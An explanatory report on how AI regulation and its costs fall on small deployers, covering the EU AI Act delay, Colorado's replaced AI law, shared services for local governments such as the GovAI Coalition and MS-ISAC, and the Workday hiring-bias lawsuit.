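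European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the Commission's plans, calling them a major rollback of EU digital protections. The delay leaves job applicants without the Act's safeguards for another 16 months, while agencies keep ranking them with AI. Discrimination and privacy laws still apply, but an applicant who doesn't know software ranked her may not realize she has a reason to use them.

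The delay also has a drawback for small deployers, because it postpones their vendors' duties as well as their own. An agency that buys a ranking tool today is already responsible under discrimination law for whom it rejects, but until December 2027 the Act gives it no right to the accuracy figures, instructions and logs that would help it avoid discriminating. An agency that can't negotiate these into its contract has to manage without them.

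For some products the wait will be much longer. If a vendor puts a tool on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The European Union made clear that this covers later sales of the same model, so an agency could buy an unchanged tool in 2029 and have none of the duties in Article 26, and its vendor would have none of the corresponding duties to the agency. Vendors of hiring software may update their products too often to benefit for long, but the rule gives them a reason to put off major improvements. Public bodies and their vendors, however, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the system hasn't changed.

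## Colorado's two attempts to divide duties between vendor and deployer

The EU postponed its rules for deployers, but Colorado repealed most of its own before they applied. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Lawmakers delayed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

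The new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It drops most of the earlier duties to prevent discrimination and focuses on telling people about the AI and letting them contest the result. Its main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said "Everybody lost and everybody won" in KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

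### One landlord under both acts

Suppose a landlord with six employees rents out 20 apartments a year and gets ten applications for each. It pays for software that scores applicants from 0 to 100 using credit, income and eviction records. It offers each apartment to the applicant with the highest score, so it rejects 180 applications a year.

Both acts cover this tool because it ranks people for housing. The 2026 act would not cover software that only summarized the applications without scoring anyone.

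| | 2024 act (never applied) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | No new duty, but a share of the liability under existing discrimination law |
| Vendor's documents for deployers | Uses, limitations, training data, how it tested the tool, how to monitor it | Uses, limitations, training data, how to monitor the tool and review its output |
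| Vendor's later warnings | Tell deployers and the attorney general about discrimination risks within 90 days of learning that the tool has probably discriminated | Tell deployers about important updates |
| Deployer's duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, a risk management program, a yearly impact assessment and a yearly check | No new duty |
| Notice before a decision | Yes, normally sent to the person | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
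| After a rejection | The main reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal to a person if technically feasible | A description of the tool's role within 30 days; on request, a way to correct data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Partial exemption below 50 employees | No exemption by size |

### The exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees

The landlord could have avoided some of the 2024 act's duties, but only by meeting several conditions for as long as it used the tool:

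- It had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees and did not train the tool on its own data.
- It used the tool only for purposes the vendor had disclosed.
- The tool continued learning from data that did not come from the landlord.
- If the vendor had given it an impact assessment similar to the one the act required, the landlord made that assessment available to applicants.

The landlord would have lost the exemption if it had let the vendor adjust the scores using former tenants' payment records. Read literally, the third condition excluded any tool that had stopped learning, although lawmakers probably meant only that further learning must not use the deployer's data.

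A landlord that met the conditions could skip the risk management program, the impact assessment, the yearly check for discrimination, and a public statement on its website about the AI it used. It still had to take reasonable care, notify applicants, explain rejections, and offer corrections and appeals. It also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the tool had discriminated, even though the exemption removed the checks most likely to reveal this.

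The vendor didn't have to do those checks instead, though it did have to supply the information needed for an impact assessment, as far as feasible. If the vendor chose not to complete an assessment itself, nobody would have assessed how the tool affected this landlord's applicants.

The act gave deployers a defense if they found and fixed a violation themselves, but only if they also complied with a recognized risk management framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A landlord that had used the exemption to avoid running a risk management program would probably not have qualified.

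School districts got less help than small firms. A district with 60 employees, most of them teachers, had to run the full program even if it had only one IT employee.

### How the new act works

The vendor must first give the landlord a general description of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations, and instructions for using and monitoring it. The vendor must also supply the information the landlord reasonably needs to write notices to applicants, and say so if it withholds any. When it releases an update likely to change the scores significantly, it must tell the landlord within a reasonable time.

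The 2024 act would also have required the vendor to describe how it had tested the tool's performance and what it had done about discrimination. The new act omits both requirements. It requires the vendor to disclose "known" limitations, so a vendor that tests less will have fewer to disclose.

Before using the tool on anyone, the landlord must tell applicants that it uses such software in its decisions and how they can learn more. A clear notice with a link on the application page is enough. Both the landlord and the vendor must keep compliance records for at least three years.

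Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the landlord must send her a letter plainly describing the decision and the tool's role in it. The letter must also explain her rights and how to request details such as the tool's name, its vendor, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The same applies if the landlord accepts her on much worse terms that are likely to keep her out, such as a deposit she can't afford. With a good template, 180 such letters a year shouldn't be much work.

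She may not learn much from the letter, though. The 2024 act entitled her to the main reasons for the decision, while the new act requires only a description of the decision and the tool's role. "We used a screening score to rank applicants, and another applicant ranked higher" might be enough. The attorney general has to adopt rules on these letters by January 1, 2027, and could require more detail.

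If the applicant asks, the landlord must explain how she can correct wrong personal data. For example, she can have the record corrected if the tool has attached another woman's eviction to it. But the right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so she cannot use it to challenge the tool for giving too much weight to a brief gap in employment.

She can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to change it. They must look at the primary evidence, such as pay slips and references, and not simply defer to the score. They also need enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. The landlord depends on the vendor for that information, but the vendor's duty to supply what the landlord needs refers to the notices, not to this review. The vendor must give instructions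 for human review "where applicable," but those instructions might not explain an individual score.

The act doesn't require the reviewer to be someone different, so in an office of six, the person who rejected her could also review that decision.

The review may also come too late to help her. If the landlord rejects her on March 1, it can send the letter as late as March 31, by which time another tenant may have moved in. A fair reviewer could then conclude that she should have had the apartment but be unable to give it to her. The act sets no deadline for the review and does not define "commercially reasonable." A landlord's small size is most likely to matter in interpreting that phrase, since a review that is reasonable for a company with 3,000 staff may not be for a company with six. The act otherwise makes no allowance for having few employees.

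### Schools and hospitals

The new act makes allowances for particular sectors. A school district that scores applicants to a selective program can use its existing procedures under FERPA, the federal law on student records, for notices, corrections and appeals, as long as they include a reasonable way to request a correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. The act doesn't cover routine scheduling or classroom personalization unless they materially influence an important decision about a student.

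Hospitals in Colorado are exempt from most of the act, except when they use AI in employment decisions. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and a fuller explanation if a tool decides who qualifies for financial assistance. The act therefore gives a small Colorado hospital no right to the vendor documents that would help it check a sepsis model.

### How a court would divide the fault

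The new act states that both vendors and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when AI materially influences a decision. A court must divide fault between them according to how much each contributed to the violation.

Say an applicant proves that the landlord's tool discriminated against her, and a court awards her $40,000. It finds that the vendor was 75% at fault for designing the score badly, and the landlord 25% at fault for ignoring complaints. The vendor would owe $30,000 and the landlord $10,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, under which she could collect the full amount from either of them, though existing law may allow it in some cases. If each owes only its own share, a small deployer does not have to pay for its vendor's faults, but the applicant loses $30,000 if the vendor goes bankrupt.

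The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the vendor "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for." If the landlord used its tenant-screening tool to choose a janitor, the landlord alone would ordinarily be liable. But if the vendor had advertised the tool for hiring, a manual that mentioned only tenants would not protect it, because advertising a use is enough to meet the condition.

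Disputes over how the landlord used the tool will be harder to resolve than disputes over what the landlord used it for. Suppose the manual tells customers to verify every eviction record by hand, and the landlord doesn't. The vendor could argue that this was not a documented manner of use. If courts accept this argument, vendors will have a reason to write demanding instructions that small customers are unlikely to follow. A court could instead find that the landlord used the tool for its intended purpose and count the skipped check toward the landlord's share of the fault. The vendor would then remain responsible for its own errors.

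A landlord that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants takes a larger risk. If the chatbot's maker did not market or configure it for such decisions, the maker does not have to give the landlord any documents and is not liable under the act's fault rules, but the landlord still has to send the notices.

### What a contract can and cannot change

Vendors often ask customers to indemnify them, which means covering the vendor's losses if someone sues. The new act voids any such clause that protects a party from liability for its own discriminatory acts. In the example, the vendor could not use its standard terms to make the landlord repay the $30,000. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this change. The change most helps customers who had no chance to negotiate.

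The landlord can't get the vendor to cover the landlord's own $10,000 either, because the ban applies to both parties. Both may still buy insurance, and the vendor can recover its premiums through the subscription price.

An indemnity clause can still protect the vendor if the landlord uses the tool for something the vendor neither intended nor promoted, and the vendor has complied with the documentation rules. For example, a landlord that used the software to choose a janitor might have to pay the vendor's legal costs as well as its own damages.

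In August 2025, House Bill 25B-1008 would have required vendors selling AI to public bodies to certify that their products met the bill's consumer protection and discrimination rules, and to pay for claims that arose if they didn't. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025), contracts mainly for AI services would have included these terms automatically, so a town with no lawyer who understood AI would have had the same protection as Denver. A committee soon reduced the bill to a delay of the 2024 act, as Wilson reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*, and the 2026 act has no equivalent protection for public bodies.

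### What the first act would have cost schools and towns

When lawmakers passed the 2024 act, their nonpartisan analysts expected it to need no new money. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) discussed local costs only for district attorneys, who might receive complaints, and did not address schools or towns as users of AI. The state's Judicial Department estimated that it would need $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, because it thought the act covered any work done within an electronic system, but the analysts thought the act applied less broadly.

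The next year the department asked for seven positions and received half of one, for a system that assigns risk scores to people on probation. Other state agencies could not agree on which of their systems the act covered, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025). A small town would have had fewer staff to work out which of its own systems were covered.

Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, warned a Senate committee of its "unintended and problematic consequences" and recommended a delay if lawmakers couldn't fix it in time (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). In August 2025, Polis called a special session, partly because, he said, the act "inadvertently imposes high costs on the state, local governments, and covered businesses" (Denver7). The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora wrote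 that Colorado could not afford the act in its current form (Colorado Politics, 2025).

The only figure for a school district came from Representative Michael Carter, who told colleagues that Aurora Public Schools expected to spend $1.5 million on compliance. Carter was well placed to know the figure because he sat on that district's board, but he also had a reason to stress it because he was sponsoring the bill that became the proposed delay. Wilson gives no breakdown and doesn't say whether the cost would recur.

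Colorado's budget director estimated that the act would cost the state government $2.5 million to $5 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. The state's IT office estimated that reviewing all state systems would cost $5.4 million a year and require 33 staff, even under a narrower version of the act. That estimate appears in the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009* (2025), which analyzes a bill that would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 staff and local governments serving fewer than 100,000 people. A committee rejected the bill.

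The analysts never estimated local costs or savings. In April 2025 they said that local agencies using AI for important decisions would have more work under one proposed amendment (Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025)). In August they said that districts and towns would save money if lawmakers replaced the 2024 act. Their lists of bodies consulted include state departments and, in 2024, district attorneys, but no school district or town.

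The new act appears to have satisfied at least some schools. Roger Gose, technology director for the Garfield County school district, represented school executives on the task force that drafted it and expected it to be workable for districts, according to The Gazette.

### Who supported the replacement

News From The States reported that Polis convened that task force on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and that the bill was almost identical to its draft. The bill relieved businesses of the compliance and reporting requirements they had found most burdensome.

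Some consumer advocates also supported it. Representatives of the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project testified in favor (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). They may have preferred a weaker law that would take effect to a stronger one that kept being delayed and was by then being challenged in court.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

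Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on its side. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser had agreed to suspend enforcement.

The order also applies to laws that amend the 2024 act. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) explains that Weiser may not begin enforcement until he has completed his rules and the court has ruled in xAI's case. If the ruling comes after January 1, 2027, landlords and schools could have duties that nobody is yet allowed to enforce.

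Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case for breaking the new act's rules on documents, notices and review. A rejected applicant can't sue over a missing letter, though she can still sue for discrimination. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation. If each of the landlord's 180 letters counted as a separate violation, failing to send any for a year could in theory cost $3.6 million.

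A small deployer is unlikely to face anything like that for an honest mistake. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable, unless the deployer broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. Unlike the 2024 act's defense, this grace period doesn't depend on following a risk management framework. That helps a landlord who doesn't know the rules, but it also lets a deployer wait for a warning before complying.

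There may be few warnings. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new act, enough to pay for 40% of a full-time lawyer's position for one year to write the rules. It provided no extra money for investigating complaints afterward, and the analysts expected those investigations to add little work.

### Where the burden went

Vendors have gained some liability but lost most of their preventive duties. They no longer have to take reasonable care under an AI-specific law, describe their tests, or report discrimination to the state. Their explicit share of fault still gives them a reason to prevent harm, but only if people who suffer discrimination find out and sue. A single applicant would struggle to detect it, because discrimination by a scoring tool usually shows up as a pattern across many decisions and she sees only her own.

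The change relieves large deployers of the most work. It matters less for the six-person landlord, because the 2024 act had already exempted the landlord from the assessment and the yearly check. The landlord no longer has a general duty of care or a duty to report discrimination, but must still notify applicants and respond to them.

Finding errors now falls largely to the people the tool rejects. Suppose it rejects 180 of the landlord's applicants, 10 of them wrongly, and a fifth of those rejected ask for human review. At half an hour each, the landlord spends 18 hours on 36 reviews instead of 90 hours on all 180. On average, those reviews will cover two of the ten mistakes. The other eight people will have received a letter that explained their rights but gave them no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

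The landlord would find more of these mistakes if it reviewed a random sample of its rejections, as the recruitment agency could. Reviewing nine a month would take four and a half hours. That would cover 108 rejections a year, and the landlord could expect to catch six of the ten errors. The new act does not require or reward this, except that a landlord who finds a fault early may avoid being sued over it later.

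## Shared services: the GovAI Coalition and other pooled arrangements

The EU and Colorado laws give deployers duties and some information, but not the staff to do the work. Small public bodies can make up part of the shortfall by sharing the work, much as small hospitals could pool their sepsis cases. A shared questionnaire costs little, but each town still has to do its own testing. A shared team that monitors live systems does far more, but it needs money for salaries every year.

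### How little capacity there is

English councils are responsible for arranging support for many children with special educational needs. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how councils use AI, including in this service. It draws on interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists between June and August 2025. Participants described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI are not the ones with the authority or ability to act. One said that councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who might not act on their feedback in good time. The same participant said that "doing best practice is only for councils with a certain amount of capacity."

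One participant cited official figures showing that only 2% of local public sector staff have a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the whole UK public sector. At that rate, a council with 500 staff would have ten such people, who would also have to keep its website and payroll system running.

Staff use AI anyway. One council recorded more than a thousand users a month visiting ChatGPT. In another example, a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment, and noticed when she read the summary that it described something completely different. The interviewee said that if she hadn't read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

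Council staff raised a similar problem at a University of Cambridge workshop. ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026) reports that councils carry responsibility for AI but can't learn enough about the products on sale. A council can test a system in its own service without knowing how the supplier built it or where it is likely to fail. The organizers suggest common requirements for suppliers and shared testing, which would save councils from repeating each other's work and give them more leverage.

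Social care providers also want help from their peers. The charity Care England and its partners surveyed 26 care leaders, most of whom used AI daily and felt fairly confident with it. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports that they saw unclear governance requirements as the greatest obstacle to adopting AI well. They also now had to check AI-generated information for accuracy, bias and completeness. The sample is too small to represent the whole sector, and the leaders' confidence is not very reassuring because most had little formal training.

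Many small governments in the United States still have no written rules for how staff may use AI. A survey of Pennsylvania officials in May and June 2026 found that 81% had no policy on generative AI, according to Pittsburgh's Public Source. Of those, 62%, or about half of everyone surveyed, thought one would be valuable. Most respondents served between 5,000 and 10,000 residents, so the survey describes small places well but can't show how far ahead larger ones are. *AI is creeping into WNC governments* (Walton, 2026) found that cities and counties in western North Carolina already use AI, under policies that vary from place to place.

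### The GovAI Coalition

The largest attempt to share this work among US governments, now called the GovAI Coalition, began in 2023, when the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data and found them hesitant to reply. Staff in other governments had the same complaint. About 50 agencies met by video in November 2023, and the group published its first templates in March 2024, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*.

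The GovAI Coalition has grown to more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies in several countries. The agencies represent small places as well as large cities. UNC School of Government's *AI Uses in North Carolina* lists Davie County and the town of Apex among the early members.

The coalition has had little money of its own. On April 7, 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn it into an independent nonprofit, which the city expected to take about nine months (Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*). A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation pays for the change. The coalition also plans to earn money from events, training and private sponsors (Macasero, *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*). Its board will consist of government officials, with no seats reserved for San José or any other city.

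Any organization can use the coalition's templates, which include:

- an AI policy and a handbook for putting it into practice
- a plan for responding to incidents
- an agreement that sets requirements for vendors
- the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance.

### A small town and a chatbot vendor

Suppose a town of 6,000 people wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about permits and trash collection. The town has a manager, a clerk, an attorney who bills by the hour and an IT contractor.

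In its quick-start slides, the GovAI Coalition advises an agency to give the policy to its leadership, the FactSheet and vendor agreement to purchasing and legal staff, the handbook to its AI expert, and the incident plan to its cybersecurity team. The AI expert is then supposed to set up a group that meets regularly. In this town, the clerk handles purchasing and also serves as the AI expert, and the group consists of her and the manager.

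The clerk first looks for the product in the coalition's registry of completed forms. If it isn't there, she sends the vendor the 23 questions. Suppose the vendor replies that it trained the chatbot on "publicly available government webpages" and measured "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Both phrases come from real forms. The clerk still doesn't know which questions the vendor used in the test, whether any of them concerned a town like hers, or who marked the answers. If residents ask 5,000 questions a year and the 90% figure holds, the chatbot will give 500 wrong answers.

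She can write back and ask to see the answers the vendor marked as wrong, and ask what the vendor does when the underlying model changes. The form may have saved her days of working out what to ask. It also makes her questions harder to dismiss, because hundreds of other governments use the same form.

Next she attaches the vendor agreement to the contract. The attorney has to check it against state law, since San José warns that the templates are not legal advice. The vendor may refuse to sign. It has little reason to rewrite its contract for one customer paying $5,000 a year, but it might accept a clause that 100 customers want. A Carnegie Endowment publication (2024) made this case for collective bargaining the month the templates came out, though one of its authors worked for San José.

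The town and the coalition's other members therefore share questions, contract terms and some bargaining power, but not the work of testing the chatbot or monitoring it once it is live. If the vendor changes the model and the chatbot starts giving last year's permit fees, the clerk will probably find out from a resident's complaint.

### What vendors write on the form

Vendors complete the FactSheet, partly because they must to join the coalition, but they often leave out what a buyer most needs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored the 39 completed forms that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

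The vendors were best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods." Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested their products on publicly available data, so a buyer couldn't compare two products or repeat a test.

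Some vendors chose flattering numbers to report. When asked about performance, one reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", but a buyer can't tell from that whether the reports are correct.

The interviews suggest several reasons for this. The coalition publishes many of the forms, so vendors treat them as advertising and worry that competitors will read anything more detailed. Many vendors also build their products on another company's model and can't find out how that company trained it. The coalition's review checks mainly that a form is complete, so each government has to judge whether the answers are adequate.

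Kuehnert and colleagues worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered at its meetings, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. They advise governments to use the form to start a conversation with a vendor and to rely on other methods, such as independent audits or trials, for technical evaluation. One agency described such a conversation, in which its vendor "felt safe in the relationship", gave an imperfect answer, and kept talking.

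That approach takes staff time, which the smallest places lack. Only one of the ten public-sector interviewees worked for a city listed at fewer than 95,000 people. That person, a finance specialist, didn't want technical detail about the AI and asked, "how does it solve the problem?" So the study contains very little evidence about how a town of 6,000 would use the form.

There is even less evidence that vendors have changed their contracts. The study examined forms rather than signed contracts, and a vendor can fill in a form without accepting any new clauses. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that states require fact sheets from vendors seeking to win or renew a contract, and that they adopt standard AI clauses. It notes that some contracts last a decade or more, so a town that signs without good terms may wait years to negotiate better ones. If fact sheets were mandatory,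 a state could reject a blank answer, but Kuehnert and colleagues warn that vendors may still have similar reasons to withhold information.

### From shared templates to shared monitoring

Public bodies can pool much more than a questionnaire. The arrangements below run from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| What they pool | Example | What each member still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | GovAI Coalition | Adapt the text, question the vendor, test and monitor |
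| Contracts | Student Data Privacy Consortium | Decide whether the product suits it, test and monitor |
| Testing | Pilots that the UK's Local Government Association coordinates | Test local details and monitor |
| Staff | New York's regional education agencies | Make decisions and act on advice |
| Live monitoring | MS-ISAC, for cyberattacks | Respond to warnings |

Regional as well as national bodies write AI policy templates. In North Carolina, the regional council Centralina worked with small towns on its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Guidance Document for Local Governments* (2024). In Washington State, the advice service MRSC collects policies from cities and counties for others to copy, and it updated the collection in May 2026, according to StateTech (2026). A town can adapt one of these policies in an afternoon, but if the policy requires "human oversight", the town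 still has to find someone to do it.

The Student Data Privacy Consortium publishes a common contract for US schools. A vendor that signs it with one district can offer the same privacy terms to others in the state, which then only have to sign. Governments also use cooperative purchasing, where one government negotiates a contract that others can buy from. This saves a small town most of the negotiating, but the town gets whatever terms the first buyer asked for.

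**Testing.** Lyu and colleagues report that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, is coordinating joint pilots of AI tools. But some of the work can't be pooled. Suppose 20 towns want to test the same chatbot, using 200 questions about state rules and 30 about each town's own fees and deadlines. At ten minutes per question, separate testing would take each town 38 hours, or 767 hours in total. If the towns tested the state questions once and shared the results, the total would fall to 133 hours, including 100 hours for local questions, or five hours per town.

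**Staff.** New York's Boards of Cooperative Educational Services let school districts share specialists none could employ alone. Twenty towns could share an AI specialist the same way. If the post cost $120,000 a year, each town would pay $6,000 and get about 90 hours of the specialist's time, enough to review a few purchases but not to monitor AI systems daily. In a looser arrangement, Pittsburgh's chief data officer and a colleague have taught a webinar for smaller municipalities in the area. The director of one group of those municipalities told Pittsburgh's Public Source that it was the only AI training for local governments she had seen in the region.

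No shared service appears to exist yet for live monitoring of the AI that local governments use, but one might not need many people. Suppose a shared team put 100 new questions to a chatbot every week on behalf of 50 towns, and the chatbot normally got 5% wrong. If the team investigated whenever it found ten or more errors, it would have a false alarm about one week in 35. If an update raised the error rate to 15%, the team would have a 94% chance of noticing within a week. At two minutes per answer, the marking would take about 173 hours a year, or three and a half hours per town.

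### MS-ISAC, a shared watch that lost its funding

US state and local governments have shared live cybersecurity monitoring for two decades. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which has staff on duty at all hours. MS-ISAC collects data from sensors on members' networks, and when it detects an attack on one member, it can warn the rest. This gives a town monitoring that it could never staff itself, just as a five-school district can't staff its own post for gun alerts.

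Federal support began in 2005 and allowed the center to offer free membership, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). In March 2025 the federal government announced a $10 million cut. The center ran on emergency money until all federal funding ended on September 30, and then began charging fees. Its members had only about six months to budget for the fees.

The center had 18,574 members on the day the funding ended and 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a fall of about 70% (Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026)). Losing members makes a shared service more expensive for those who stay, because much of its cost is fixed. For example, a hypothetical fixed cost of $10 million a year would be $538 per member with 18,574 members and $1,780 with 5,618.

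To protect its smallest members, the center lets governments with annual budgets below $25 million apply for a free first year, and it also offers discounts. In June, 254 of its 1,592 members of that size were getting this help. Fifteen states had bought memberships that covered all their local governments. But when Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies lost the shared threat information they had received through the state's membership. Towns there can still copy an AI policy from MRSC, which costs far less to maintain.

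The funding cuts seem to have hurt MS-ISAC's data less than its membership. It still receives readings from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, its operator, the Center for Internet Security, judges the effect on its threat intelligence to be "minimal overall". The operator has an obvious interest in saying so while it is recruiting members, but the sensor figures support it. If the operator is right, the cuts mainly harm the governments that left, not the quality of the remaining data.

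MS-ISAC is an imperfect model for shared monitoring of AI. A malicious web address threatens every member, so one town's discovery protects the others, but finding that a chatbot gets one town's parking rules wrong may not help any other town. A sensor can also recognize an attack from network traffic, whereas a team monitoring AI has to know the right answer, which may be in a town clerk's files. Shared monitoring would therefore work best for faults in the product itself, such as a bad update that affects every customer.

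### Objections to sharing

Some people will use a shared service without paying for it. This does no harm with templates, because another town can copy a policy at no extra cost, and vendors that are asked the same questions everywhere have more reason to prepare good answers. But the National League of Cities keeps its October 2026 guide, *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City*, behind a member login. That protects the value of membership but shuts out towns that can't afford to join.

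Monitoring can't rely on goodwill in the same way, because someone has to pay the people on duty. Statewide membership solves much of this problem, since the state pays once and no town has to decide whether to contribute, but it doesn't ensure that towns take part. *Standing Strong Together*, from MS-ISAC's operator, the Center for Internet Security, reports that statewide deals make more than 25,000 local bodies eligible for MS-ISAC. Only 2,895 had joined through their states by mid-June. Signing up takes little work, but somebody in the town has to know about the offer.

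A service with one main funder can collapse when that funder leaves, as MS-ISAC nearly did. The GovAI Coalition is at an earlier and more fragile stage. The Packard Foundation records its $150,000 grant as 12 months of core support, enough to pay for perhaps one or two employees. Several sources of income would make the coalition safer, but if AI vendors become sponsors, it will depend on companies whose answers it is supposed to help governments question. Fees that rise with a member's budget avoid that conflict, although many members may leave when a free service starts charging, as MS-ISAC's experience shows. A funder could at least promise two or three years' notice before withdrawing, so that towns have time to budget.

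Sharing also makes it less clear who is at fault when nobody catches an error. The town usually keeps its legal duty, whoever does the checking, and a coalition funded by small grants couldn't pay much in damages. The town may assume that the shared team is watching, while the team assumes that the town reads its warnings. At Kenwood High School, people canceled a false alert in one system while the police responded through another. A written agreement can prevent some of this confusion by naming the person in each town who receives warnings and setting a deadline for that person to act. It should also specify whether the shared team may switch off the chatbot itself, which a town with nobody on duty at night might well prefer.

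The most serious objection is that members who rely on the same test will all miss the same fault. Suppose 50 towns use a chatbot that gives wrong answers in Spanish. If each town tested it separately and had only a 10% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one would find it is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

A skilled shared team with an 80% chance of finding the fault would miss it one time in five, and all 50 towns would then keep using the chatbot.

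However, this comparison overstates the value of separate testing, because it assumes that all 50 towns run a test and that the one that finds the fault tells the others. Most small towns would run no test. If only three did, the chance of finding the fault would be 27%. The shared team's chance is much higher, and it can improve further by letting members add their own questions and report strange answers. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the GovAI Coalition help governments exchange their experiences as buyers. A clerk who notices that the chatbot fails in Spanish could then warn the other 49 towns, even if the shared test had missed it.

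## Vendor liability: Workday and the Los Angeles school chatbot

A shared team can discover that a product is faulty, but it can't make the vendor pay for the harm, as a court can. A lawsuit against the US software company Workday may determine how far American courts will make vendors pay when their hiring software discriminates. Compensation also depends on the vendor having money, and the startup that built a chatbot for the Los Angeles schools went bankrupt within months of launching it.

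### The claim against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has a finance degree, anxiety and depression. From 2017 on, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and he says all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests nobody had read it. Another job closely matched his existing contract work for the same company.

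In 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He alleges that its tools were trained on biased data and use personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intends it to. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

Workday answered that it only sells software and that the federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether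 a person or a program then does that job.

Most software vendors would not qualify as agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire, so its maker is not an agent.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without the agent theory, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

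Mobley lost on three points. Lin found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had not shown any sign that it meant to discriminate. She also dismissed his claim that Workday had broken California law by aiding employers' discrimination, because he had not said which employers discriminated or how Workday knew, but she let him revise that claim.

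### What the agent theory does for a small employer

The theory lets plaintiffs sue the vendor as well as the employer. Lin repeated the settled rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating their hiring. An attorney quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) advises employers to screen even vendors that advertise their products as free of bias. A 20-person firm therefore can't defend itself by citing its vendor's advertising.

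In practice, though, the firm might face fewer lawsuits. An applicant rejected by many employers has good reason to sue the vendor they all use, as Mobley did, and the vendor also has more money than a small firm.

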